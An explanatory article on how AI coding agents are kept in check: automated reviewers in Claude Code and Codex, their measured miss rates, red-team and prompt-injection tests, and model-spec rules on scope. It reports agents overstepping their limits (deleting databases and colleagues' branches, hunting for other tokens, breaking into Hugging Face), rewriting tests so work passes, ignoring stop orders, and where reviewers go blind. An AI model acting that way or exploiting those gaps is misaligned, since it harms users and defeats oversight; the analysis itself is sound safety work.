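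The web version of Anthropic's Claude Code already does some of this checking for Git. The agent works in a sandbox that never contains the user's Git credentials. According to Anthropic, a proxy outside the sandbox checks each Git request, for example to confirm that it uploads only to the session's branch, and adds the real credentials only if the request passes. Such a proxy would presumably have stopped the agent that was asked to "clean up old branches" from deleting a colleague's branch, so nobody would have had to look for a copy.

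## Automated reviewers that approve commands for the user

An automated reviewer decides in the user's place whether an agent should run a command. Many of these decisions can't be made by a rule written in advance, like a proxy rule that confines an agent's uploads to one branch. For example, whether an agent should run `rm -rf build` depends on what the folder holds and what the user asked for.

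Anthropic described Claude Code's auto mode in March 2026, and OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April. Auto mode reviews most shell commands, while Auto-review reviews only actions that need to go beyond the sandbox. Both companies have published error rates for their reviewers, and outsiders have since tested auto mode under harder conditions.

### How auto mode handles an action

Claude Code puts each tool call through a fixed series of checks, and the first one that applies settles the matter. According to Anthropic, the current order is:

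1. The user's standing rules apply first, apart from the broad allow rules that auto mode suspends.
2. Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder. The exceptions are edits to certain protected files, which go to the reviewer, and the first read outside the project, which prompts the user.
3. The reviewer judges nearly everything else, including shell commands, network requests and tasks that Claude hands to a subagent.
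4. If the reviewer blocks the call, Claude receives the reason and can try something else.

Auto mode leaves edits to the project's files largely unchecked, as the sandbox does. Anthropic's reasons are that reviewing them would slow down routine coding and that the user can check them through version control, but the second reason doesn't hold for uncommitted work. A shell command that deletes those files does go to the reviewer.

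The reviewer follows fixed instructions, except for three parts that users and organisations can adapt: which systems to trust, which actions to block and which exceptions to make. The March version had more than twenty rules for blocking actions that destroy data or send it elsewhere, weaken security, rely on untrusted code or bypass the safeguards on shared systems.

Anthropic has since added many more rules. The reviewer now blocks an agent from disabling a test that guards a login system, for instance, or deleting a database that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name. Anthropic has also loosened at least one rule. The March list blocked pushes directly to a project's main branch, but the current defaults allow them in the repository the user is working in.

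Anthropic designed the reviewer never to approve some actions, such as sending code or secrets to an untrusted outside destination, even if the user has approved them. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

### What the reviewer gets to read

In the March design, the reviewer received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removed the agent's prose and the results of its tool calls.

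Anthropic removed the agent's prose from the reviewer's input so that the agent couldn't persuade the reviewer to approve a command. An agent about to delete a branch may write that the user implicitly approved this earlier, and a reviewer that reads the claim may accept it. The reviewer doesn't see tool results either, because they can contain prompt injections. Suppose a file contains instructions to send the project's passwords to some address. The reviewer never reads the file, so the file can't mislead it. If the agent tries to follow the instructions, the reviewer sees a command that sends the passwords, and nothing in the user's request explains that command. A separate scanner checks tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to anything that looks like planted instructions.

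Anthropic also tried giving the reviewer the prose and the results, but this made it worse at catching overreach. Anthropic thinks this is partly because a longer transcript is harder to read. When the reviewer saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest cases of overreach but blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, a reviewer that doesn't see tool results can't tell whether the agent found the name in a list or made it up. The reviewer also can't read code that was already in the project. It can check `python tidy.py` if the agent wrote the script during the session, because an earlier tool call contains the script's text, but it can't check a malicious build script that came with somebody else's code and runs during `cargo build`.

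Since March, Anthropic has added selected facts to what the reviewer receives, including the project's instruction file and whether a push goes to a public or private repository. Claude Code also runs `git status` before a command that could discard uncommitted work, so that the reviewer has a record of what the user might lose. The default reviewing model has changed from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, and in many sessions Anthropic's servers now do the review as part of the main model's requests. Claude Code denies an action if the server returns no verdict on it.

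Subagents need extra checks because Claude assigns their tasks, but in a subagent's own session every task looks like a request from the user. The reviewer checks the task before the subagent starts, each action the subagent takes, and the finished work. If the last check finds a problem, Claude still receives the subagent's report, with a warning attached.

### Two stages and the March results

Most actions are harmless, so having a model reason at length about each one would be slow and expensive. Anthropic splits the review into two stages. The first stage is instructed to err on the side of blocking and gives a one-word answer. The second stage runs only if the first blocks the action. It reads the same material, reasons through it and makes the final decision.

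The second stage reviews only the actions that the first stage blocked, so it can overturn a block but can't catch anything the first stage missed. In Anthropic's tests, it removed most of the false alarms but also added misses by allowing some actions that the first stage had correctly blocked.

| Test set | Cases | What Anthropic measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
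| Employees' ordinary tool calls | 10,000 | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreach | 52 | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The real overreach cases are the most relevant, but there are only 52 of them. The reviewer missed about nine, or 17%. With so small a sample, its true miss rate for dangerous actions could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30% (95% interval).

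How Anthropic collected the cases adds to the doubt. They come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, which a reviewer may well miss more often. Anthropic also tuned the first stage on these same cases, which tends to make the results look better than they would on new ones.

The false-alarm rate comes from use by Anthropic's staff and may not hold elsewhere. The reviewer treats unfamiliar servers and storage as untrusted until someone lists them in its settings, so a company that hasn't done this could have many more commands blocked.

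### Ten dangerous actions in 10,000

Suppose 10,000 of an agent's actions reach the reviewer, and ten of them are dangerous. At the March rates, the results would be roughly as follows.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 849 | 40 |
| Dangerous actions blocked | 9 | 8 |
| Dangerous actions missed | 1 | 2 |

The second stage avoids about 800 false alarms but misses one more dangerous action. This tradeoff seems worthwhile, because many users would switch to bypass mode if a reviewer blocked one action in twelve, and all ten dangerous actions would then run. The miss rate is uncertain, however, so the number of misses could just as easily be one or three as two.

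Even with both stages, only about one block in six would concern a dangerous action, which makes it hard to judge a reviewer by how often it blocks something. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, include a denial, and cites this as evidence that the reviewer is useful. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless reviewed actions has about a 10% chance of at least one denial, so most of the denials at Gusto might be false alarms.

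Most false alarms cause the user little trouble, because Claude is told why the command was blocked and usually finds another way. But each time an agent retries something dangerous, the reviewer has another chance to miss it. If an agent tried the same dangerous thing three times, and the reviewer had an independent 17% chance of missing each attempt, there would be a 43% chance of at least one getting through. The real figure is probably lower, because the same reviewer will tend to judge similar attempts alike, and Claude Code tells the agent not to work around a block.

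Auto mode pauses after 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and Claude Code goes back to prompting the user. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action in question. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, three false alarms in a row would almost never happen by chance, so such a run usually has a common cause. Anthropic says the reviewer usually lacks information about the user's systems, but an agent that keeps pursuing a forbidden goal would also be blocked repeatedly.

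An unattended run has no user to prompt. In March, Claude Code ended the run when it reached either limit. Now it refuses the action and lets Claude keep working. A long overnight job can therefore continue after a few false alarms, but an agent pursuing a bad plan can also keep looking for ways to carry it out.

### When a vague request passes for consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

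In Anthropic's example, a user asks an agent to "clean up the PR", or pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can review before it joins the main project. The agent might fix a typo or rewrite the description, but it might also force-push, which replaces the branch's history on the server and can erase a colleague's work. The reviewer flags the force-push as dangerous but approves it because the user's request seems related. In other cases, the reviewer treated the user's approval of one earlier, similar action as permission for the next.

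Anthropic already instructs the reviewer to treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and to treat "can we fix this?" as a question rather than an order. Anthropic tried further changes to the wording, but each did more harm than good.

This problem is hard to fix because people delegate work to avoid spelling out every step. Somebody who asks an agent to publish a new version of a website wants it to run some risky commands. Requiring explicit consent for each of these would take as much of the user's attention as an approval prompt, while a reviewer that accepted any related request as consent would block very little.

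Anthropic has since moved toward the stricter reading. To clear a block, the user's message now has to name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" isn't enough unless the user also names the branch. The approval covers one action unless the user says it is a standing approval. Prohibitions are treated just as strictly. If a user says not to deploy until they have reviewed the code, only a later message from the user lifts the ban, even if Claude thinks the condition has been met.

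Having the user type a branch's name may work better than an approval prompt, because a user can click "yes" without reading but can't easily type the name without thinking about which branch it is. Anthropic's August announcement gives no new miss rate for real overreach, so it is unclear whether this has reduced the misses.

### Codex's Auto-review

Codex relies mainly on its sandbox. Auto-review approves or denies the agent's requests to go beyond it, but doesn't widen the sandbox or change what needs approval.

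*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes how an automated reviewer works inside OpenAI. Of every 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Manual approval would have interrupted users 720 times. OpenAI calls these numbers illustrative because they depend on the work and on the user's sandbox setup.

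The snapshot is good evidence that Auto-review rarely interrupts people, but much weaker evidence about its safety. In a separate sample of requests that OpenAI's staff had approved themselves, Auto-review approved 99.1%. If all of those requests were harmless, its false-alarm rate is 0.9%, and it would deny six or seven of 720 harmless requests. So all seven denials in the snapshot could have been false alarms.

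OpenAI's own traffic contained too few dangerous actions to test the reviewer on, so OpenAI mostly used synthetic ones. The reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic overreach cases, which included unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. It denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload files. When OpenAI added injections that tried to delete or tamper with data, the denial rate fell to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues write that the reviewer mostly allowed those cases because they weren't serious enough, and that researchers often agreed.

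Auto-review's miss rate of about 10% on overreach is not directly comparable with auto mode's 17%. OpenAI tested Auto-review on invented cases, while Anthropic tested auto mode on real ones, and real overreach may be harder to recognise. The reviewers also check different sets of commands. A command that wipes a folder inside the project would go to Claude Code's reviewer, but in Codex it would normally run in the sandbox without review.

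The two also differ in what they read. OpenAI gives its reviewer the relevant tool results and the messages the agent showed to the user, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also look things up with read-only commands, though it rarely does. It can therefore find out where the agent got the name of a job, which auto mode's reviewer often can't. But instructions planted in a tool result can reach Auto-review too. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands, and the company says it doesn't expect such a system ever to offer firm guarantees.

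After a denial, Codex tells the agent not to try to get the same result another way. Codex ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last fifty reviews. The user can approve the exact action that was denied for one retry. The reviewer still checks the retry and can deny it again if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

Trębacz and colleagues also warn against relying on Auto-review to stop a model that is hiding its aims. Such a model could write an innocent-looking request, or do damage inside the sandbox, where nothing reviews its actions.

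### Two tests that Anthropic arranged

Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, spent two weeks attacking auto mode in a pilot project with Anthropic. It inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and checked whether the reviewer blocked them. Anthropic then improved the reviewer using some of the successful attacks, and Apollo retested it with others that Anthropic had never had access to.

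The improved reviewer caught about half of these new attacks that the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across all the attacks, old and new, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The gain on unseen attacks is encouraging because it means Anthropic did more than patch the examples it was shown, but the 7% also covers attacks it had studied. Anthropic doesn't say how many attacks there were or whether false alarms increased, and a reviewer can miss fewer attacks just by blocking more commands. Anthropic also cautions that the attacks were far more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so the rate doesn't apply to ordinary use.

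Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) lists several problems that developers of such reviewers still face. One is defining what it means for a user to authorise an action, especially when a task runs for hours or days. Another is deciding when the reviewer should step in. Blocking risky changes as soon as the agent writes them will stop a lot of work that would never have done harm, but waiting until the agent runs or publishes them gives the reviewer fewer chances to catch them.

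The second test concerned prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each, with and without a reviewer. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as stolen data or financial fraud.

| Share of attacks that succeeded | Bypass mode | With automated review |
|---|---|---|
| Recent Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% | 0% |
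| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. However, this is almost no evidence about the reviewer. The result is mainly due to the Claude models themselves, which resisted nearly every attack in bypass mode too. If each of the three faced 720 attempts in bypass mode, the 0.09% success rate there means two successes in 2,160, so auto mode had at most a couple of attacks left to stop.

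Codex's results show a bigger difference between the two modes, but it can't all be attributed to Auto-review, because full access also switches off the sandbox. Anthropic notes that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results came out. Both products also used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, without the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions.

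Even if all 720 attempts had been independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of 0.4%. Ten runs of the same scenario are not independent, so the true rate could be higher. More importantly, Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, whereas somebody attacking a particular product would adapt the attack to it. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that an outside researcher, Rehberger, published two attacks in August 2026 that succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode. One worked in three of five runs, and two versions of the other worked in three of five and four of five. These samples are too small to establish a success rate, but they show that auto mode doesn't stop every attack.

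Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who has long warned about prompt injection on his blog, accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he wanted more independent confirmation of the injection results, and preferred to look for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

### An independent test with ambiguous requests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the weakness Anthropic had described in judging what the user has consented to. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests in four areas: deleting old Git branches, cancelling jobs on a shared cluster, restarting services and deleting stored files. The requests vary in how clearly they name the target, how many items they could apply to, and whether a mistake would affect a test system or a live one. One of the vaguer requests is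 "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". For each request, a fixed answer key lists the items the agent may touch.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked through the requests in auto mode in a simulated environment. It attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them were unauthorised. Auto mode let 115 of those 142 through, a miss rate of 81.0% (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

That figure describes the whole permission system, including the project edits that auto mode doesn't review. For the actions that reached the reviewer, the miss rate was 70.3% (64 of 91). The reviewer also blocked 31.9% of the authorised actions it judged (22 of 69), so leniency alone doesn't explain its errors. It was stricter with live systems than with test systems, which produced many more false alarms but only somewhat fewer misses.

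The 70.3% figure is the fairer measure of the reviewer. The unreviewed edits count as dangerous partly because Ji and colleagues used project files to stand in for live systems in their simulation. In most software projects, a user could reverse a bad edit with Git. Ji and colleagues respond that some real projects contain files that control live systems, and the gap matters for those.

The difference between 70% and Anthropic's 17% is plausibly due to how AmPermBench is designed. It puts authorised and unauthorised items side by side, with names that differ by a few characters. To tell them apart, a reviewer would need to know who owns each item and which ticket it belongs to. That information is usually in the tool results, which auto mode withholds to protect the reviewer from planted instructions. As a result, the reviewer usually can't check whether the agent has picked the right item.

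Anthropic lists the request to "clean up old branches" among the cases auto mode would block. In AmPermBench's branch tasks, however, the reviewer judged all 22 unauthorised actions, which were Git commands, and let 17 through. Some affected only the user's local branches, but the result still casts doubt on how reliably auto mode would have saved the colleague's work.

Auto mode made little difference to how the tasks ended. Claude safely completed 32.8% of the 128 tasks in auto mode and 29.7% in bypass mode, a difference of four tasks that could easily be due to chance.

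These rates don't apply to everyday programming, where most requests are further from the limit of what the user has authorised. Each request was run only once, and another Claude model judged the actions. A person checked 50 of its judgements and agreed with 44. Ji and colleagues tested the April 2026 version, before Anthropic changed the reviewing model and tightened the rules on consent. Rerunning the tests on the current version would be the simplest way to find out whether those changes worked.

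### Judging a command by what it does

Even a reviewer that always understood what the user had consented to could not judge code it never receives. *Shall We Approve?* tested this with 102 tasks in which a user asks the agent to run one of a project's tools, and the tool also deletes or overwrites a file it should leave alone. With auto mode, 62.7% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% for the same agent with no reviewer. On a broader set of 682 tasks, the figures were 14.8% and 19.7%.

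This test used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewer, so the results apply more to auto mode's design than to the product Anthropic sells. The runs with no reviewer also used a different harness, which may explain some of the difference.

In a more controlled comparison, the researchers replaced the reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode with their own system, which judges each command from a record of its effects in a trial run. They kept the agent and the reviewing model the same. Harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9% on the tasks with hidden damage, and from 14.8% to 10.0% on the broader set.

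Making a reviewer stricter doesn't achieve the same thing as giving it a record of effects. Each of the 102 tasks had a safe twin, with the same request and command but a harmless tool. In the researchers' own harness, a reviewer that read the whole conversation but had no record of effects cut harm to 17.6%. However, it also blocked 61.8% of the safe twins because it couldn't tell them from the dangerous versions. With the record, harm fell to 7.8% and the reviewer blocked only 1.0% of the twins. The delay was about the same, at a median of three seconds per command.

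The researchers designed both the system and the 102 tasks, and they did not test an attacker that tries to behave well during the trial run and badly later. Trial runs work only for effects that the system can reverse, so the researchers cut off the network during each one. In the PocketOS case, a trial run would have recorded that the agent tried to contact Railway. It could not have shown that Railway would delete the backups along with the database, because only Railway's servers could carry out that request.

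## How the model itself asks, stops and keeps to the task

Once the PocketOS agent had an access token with broad rights, little except its own judgment could have stopped it from deleting the company's database. If it had reported its credentials problem and waited for an answer, the company would have kept the database. Such restraint is the only control that works before the agent chooses a command.

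### Allowed but not asked for

A permission usually applies to many tasks, not just the one the user requested. If the harness's rules let an agent edit a project's files to fix a typo, they also let it rewrite half the project. Zhong and colleagues attribute 50 of their 290 reports partly to a model that understood the task but went beyond it. One agent that had to find a file in the project searched the user's whole home directory. Another was told to delete only the files it had created, but it deleted all the project's code.

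*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes this as a gap between an agent's mandate and its authority, roughly what the task calls for and what the agent's access makes possible. In its main example, three developers on one team had turned off approval prompts, and their machines held credentials that reached production databases. While debugging, two of the agents each deleted a table on production systems with `DROP TABLE`. No data was lost, because each was a temporary table that the developer had just made and planned to rebuild. But no independent check would have stopped the agents if they had picked the wrong table. The example is anonymised and can't show how common such setups are.

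Removing the production credentials would have been the better fix there. But nobody can change an agent's permissions for every request, and some harmful actions need only ordinary access. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), a catalogue of 199 incidents with AI agents, attributes 27 of them to high-impact actions that lacked a confirmation, a limit or a narrower scope. In one case, coding agents used employees' accounts to push internal screenshots to public repositories. Those agents presumably needed to push code, and only somebody who understood the task could tell that the screenshots didn't belong there.

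### What OpenAI and Anthropic want from their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave, has detailed rules for agents. Before a long task, the model and the user should share an understanding of its scope, meaning which smaller goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop to ask. Sometimes the product's settings define the scope. For instance, the model can edit code without asking if the user has switched on automatic code changes. When booking a business trip to London, the model should instead propose terms, such as a budget of $4,000 and 24 hours to make the bookings, and wait for the user to agree.

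The model must then keep to the scope, even if going further seems to be in the user's interest. If it can't finish the job within that scope, it should say so and ask for a wider one. This rule would cover the agent in Anthropic's log that hit a login error and went looking for other access tokens. Any subagents must keep to the same scope and obey a later order to stop.

Within the scope, the model should cause few side effects and prefer steps that are easy to reverse. Before an irreversible step, it might make a backup or do a trial run. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a mailbox cleanup that includes deleting old promotional emails. The model should offer to archive them instead, and to show the user a list of newsletters before it unsubscribes from any.

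OpenAI also wanted the scope recorded in structured fields for the permitted tools, the deadline and the maximum cost, so that the platform could enforce it. A harness could check those fields without relying on the model, but a condition such as "only branches nobody needs" would be harder to check.

OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec, and the current edition dates from 29 October 2026. According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, the model still may not exceed the agreed limits, even for the user's own good. In a new example, a user wants the model to get a $150 airline fee waived by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. The model may not invent a death in the family, and should admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay. Coding agents can cheat in a similar way when a user wants the tests to pass. In three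 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the agent changed what the tests checked for instead of fixing the program.

Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the new edition also adds guidance on supporting human oversight and correction. But the new edition moves the rule on side effects from the "root" level, which only OpenAI can change, to the "user" level, which a user can explicitly override. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz regrets this in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, his comparison of the two editions, though he reports that Claude Opus saw no practical difference, given what users could already do. The change makes sense for a programmer working in a disposable environment, where there is little to protect. But under the 2025 rules, developers who build products on OpenAI's models can also override user-level rules, so the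 person whose files are at risk may not be the one who relaxed the rule.

Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. The airline example supports him, since few people would defend inventing a death. A request like "Clean up old branches" is harder, because every step looks like part of the job.

Anthropic's counterpart is a constitution for Claude. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Outsiders can test compliance with a rule, such as a $4,000 spending limit, more easily than they can verify good character, though character might help more in situations that no rule anticipated. The two companies want similar behaviour when a task is ambiguous, and Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions in such cases.

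These documents describe the companies' aims. OpenAI said its current models do not yet fully reflect the new edition, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

### Instructions that the model ignores or loses

In 56 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the model failed to follow an explicit instruction. In 38 of them it ignored the instruction, and in 28 it lost the instruction when the harness condensed a long session to fit the model's limited context. Ten reports involved both.

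The two failures call for different remedies. One agent wrote that it gets focused on solving the problem and skips checking the rules. Such explanations are weak evidence of the cause, but better training could plausibly make a model more likely to check the rules. Zhong and colleagues point out that training can't help a model follow an instruction that is no longer in its context. In that case, the harness has to preserve the instruction, or the user has to put it somewhere more durable than a chat message.

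Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and it didn't stop when she told it to. Yan doesn't say whether the agent had ignored the first instruction or lost it. Both of her safeguards were messages to the model, so they worked only if the model followed them. A control in the software, such as the Escape key in Claude Code, works even if the model doesn't follow instructions, but the user still has to use it in time.

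Her job, working through an inbox, is close to OpenAI's mailbox example, in which the model offers to archive the messages. A model that archived her messages without asking first would have done little damage, because she could have moved them back. Preferring reversible steps therefore gives some protection when a model fails to ask.

### "Don't push yet"

A programmer who wants to read an agent's changes before they go to the team's server can type "don't push yet". In Claude Code, how much protection this instruction gives depends on the permission mode.

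| How the user sets the limit | What applies it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A message, in bypass mode | The model | The model ignores or loses the message |
| A message, in manual mode | The model, then an approval prompt | The model tries to push and the user approves without reading |
| A message, in auto mode | The model, then the automated reviewer | The message drops out of the session, or the reviewer misjudges the command |
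| An ask rule for `git push *` | The harness, then the user | The user approves without reading, or the command takes a form the rule doesn't match |
| A deny rule for `git push *` | The harness | The command takes a form the rule doesn't match |

In Anthropic's auto mode, the reviewer enforces the message only while it remains in the conversation. If the message drops out, an ordinary push runs without a permission prompt. A deny rule is more reliable because it is stored in a settings file, which condensing the session doesn't change.

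A deny rule is poorly suited to "don't push *yet*", though, because it would keep blocking the push after the programmer had read the changes, until they edited the settings. Anthropic suggests an ask rule for people who want a human checkpoint while staying in auto mode. The rule stays in force throughout a long session and lets the push through once the user agrees. As with any approval prompt, the user might agree without paying attention, but a programmer who wrote the rule that morning in order to read the changes has a specific reason to check them.

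Approvals stated in conversation also depend on the transcript, and the reviewer interprets them narrowly. If an approval is lost from the transcript, the reviewer blocks an action the user had allowed, and the user can approve it again from a list of recently blocked actions. Losing a prohibition is worse because the forbidden action may run. So it makes sense to state approvals in the chat and write important prohibitions as rules.

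### When a question is worth the interruption

A model that asked about everything would bring back approval fatigue. OpenAI warned in the 2025 edition that needless confirmations could teach users to confirm automatically. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes agents as filling in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the real world.

A rough calculation shows where to draw the line. Say that answering a question costs the user a minute, that the agent has misread the request with probability *p*, and that acting on the misreading would cost *L* minutes to repair. Asking is worthwhile when

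*p* × *L* > 1.

If rebuilding a colleague's branch takes two hours, the agent should ask even when the chance of a mistake is just above 1 in 120. For a bad edit that Git can undo in two minutes, it should ask only when it is more likely to be wrong than right. *L* is very large for irreversible losses, so a cautious model and a careful user would both concentrate on them.

Such actions may be fairly rare. Claude rated a sample of nearly a million tool calls by Anthropic's customers and judged 0.8% of them to be irreversible. An agent that paused only before those would ask about once in 125 actions. However, the customers' agents did all kinds of work, and Claude had to judge each call in isolation. The effects of a shell command are often hard to predict, so an agent in a terminal would probably either ask more often or miss some of the dangerous steps.

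When nobody is there to answer, a question asked at midnight can hold up a job for eight hours, and it makes no sense to wait that long to avoid a two-hour repair. Rather than wait or delete the branches, the agent can finish the rest of the job and list them for the user to decide on in the morning.

All this assumes that the model can estimate *p* reasonably well. An agent that mistakes a production database for a test one, as Claude Opus 5 reportedly did in July, may see no reason to ask. Asking prevents only the mistakes that a model suspects it might be making, and some of the worst mistakes are ones it doesn't suspect.

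### How often Claude asks

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared how often Claude stopped to ask for clarification with how often users interrupted it in 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions. Both happened more on complex tasks, but Claude's questions increased faster. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted. A blog post about the study by Cosmic, a software vendor, puts the rates on the most complex tasks at 16.4% of turns for Claude's questions and 7.1% for interruptions. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop.

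Anthropic also had Claude sort the reasons for a large sample of stops and interruptions. These were the most common:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or supply technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostics | 21% | Claude was too slow, got stuck or did too much | 17% |
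| To find out what an unclear request meant | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for credentials or access it lacked | 12% | They preferred to do the next step on their own | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only about one stop in nine was a request for approval. Most of the others were about how to do the job, so the high rate of questions is mainly evidence that Claude consults its users, and much weaker evidence that it pauses before doing something dangerous. The requests for credentials are more encouraging, because an agent that asks for a missing key is doing what Anthropic's overeager agent should have done instead of searching for other tokens.

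Anthropic takes the rise in questions on more complex tasks to mean that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. It also cautions that Claude may be asking unnecessary questions or stopping at the wrong moments, and that product features such as plan mode may affect the figures. The number of questions Claude asked doesn't show how often it carried on when it should have asked, which one would need to know to judge its restraint. The figures also rely on Claude's own classifications, which is a weakness because privacy rules kept Anthropic's researchers from checking the underlying sessions by hand.

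The figures may also no longer describe a typical session, because they predate auto mode, which Anthropic says "nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions". Claude still asks questions if the user's request or a skill (a stored set of instructions for a particular kind of job) explicitly relies on them. Most new sessions now start in auto mode, which discourages the questions about ambiguous tasks that Anthropic trains Claude to ask.

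There is a case for this, since people choose auto mode to avoid interruptions and the reviewer is there to catch dangerous commands. But the reviewer is weakest where asking the user would help most. In the AmPermBench tests, for example, it often couldn't tell which of several similarly named items the user meant, and the user could have settled many of those cases in a few seconds. Anyone who gives an agent a vague cleanup job in auto mode is therefore better off explicitly telling it to ask first, for example to list the branches and wait before deleting any. That is still only an instruction to the model, though the reviewer should enforce it too.

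### Whether newer models keep to their task

Incidents without an attacker are becoming more common in the public record. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, they rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, while incidents with an attacker rose from 50 to 59. Part of the increase may come from companies publishing more about their own tests, since 28 of the 199 incidents came from vendors' evaluations. But even if all 28 were attacker-free and from 2026, that would leave 49 others, compared with 13 in 2025. The trend suggests that any improvement in models' restraint has not kept up with the extra work people give them. It doesn't show that models have become less restrained, because the growing use of agents could account for much of the remaining increase.

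The best-known case involves OpenAI's agents, which broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. Because their apparent motive was tied to the test they had been set, the case is an extreme form of overreach. An evaluation of hacking skills invites such behaviour far more than a request to fix a bug does, so the case is weak evidence of how often a coding agent would go that far.

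In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This indicates that OpenAI was not willing to leave the problem entirely to sandboxes and reviewers, though a second-hand account of private tests can't establish how often the model overstepped, or whether it did so more than models already on sale.

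## Opt-in switches and who may turn them on

However well a model restrains itself, users still have to decide whether they want an AI in their terminal program at all and, if so, whether it may act without asking. People call both decisions "opting in", but a user can want an AI to answer questions and still not want it to run commands without asking.

### An AI that users didn't expect

iTerm2 is a free terminal program for the Mac. On 20 May 2024, iTerm2 (2024) announced version 3.5, with "ChatGPT integration" in its list of new features. The integration was mainly a way to look up and write commands, and it did nothing until the user entered a key for OpenAI's paid service. Many users objected anyway. Reed, in *iTerm2 and the Gap Between Developers and Users*, puts much of this down to surprise. The feature had been in development for at least a year, in a beta version and on the roadmap,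 but he and most other users had no idea it was coming.

Users also had reasons besides surprise. Passwords and private code appear on a terminal's screen, so some users wanted a program that could not send text to an AI company, whatever its settings. Others feared that their employers would ban iTerm2. A common reply was that removing one feature wouldn't make a terminal secure, because it can already start any program, including one that sends data to strangers. That is true of a deliberate attack, but these users were mostly worried about accidents.

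iTerm2's developer then moved the code that the AI features need for network requests into a separate plug-in. According to iTerm2, this ensures there's "no way to accidentally send information from the terminal over the network". A walk-through from July 2024, *iTerm2のAIプラグインを試してみた* (2024), shows what opting in then involved. The user downloaded the plug-in, put it in the Applications folder, ticked a box to enable the AI features and supplied an OpenAI key. Nobody is likely to do all that by mistake.

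Other products have an off switch instead. Zed (2025) added a setting that disables every AI feature in its editor, after hearing from people who couldn't use them or preferred not to. Warp says its terminal program, which has built-in agents, has had a similar switch. For most users, an off switch works as well as a missing plug-in. But an employer that must show that no AI is present can verify a missing plug-in more easily, because an off switch leaves the code on the machine and somebody could turn it back on.

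### Reading, typing and running commands

Installing iTerm2's plug-in doesn't give the AI access to the terminal. iTerm2's *AI Chat* describes a plain chat as only a conversation with the model. To give the AI more access, the user links the chat to a terminal session and sets each of eight permissions to "never", "ask" or "always". These permissions include viewing the session's contents, running commands, sending keystrokes and writing files. If a permission is set to "never", iTerm2 doesn't offer the model the functions that depend on it, so the model can't request them.

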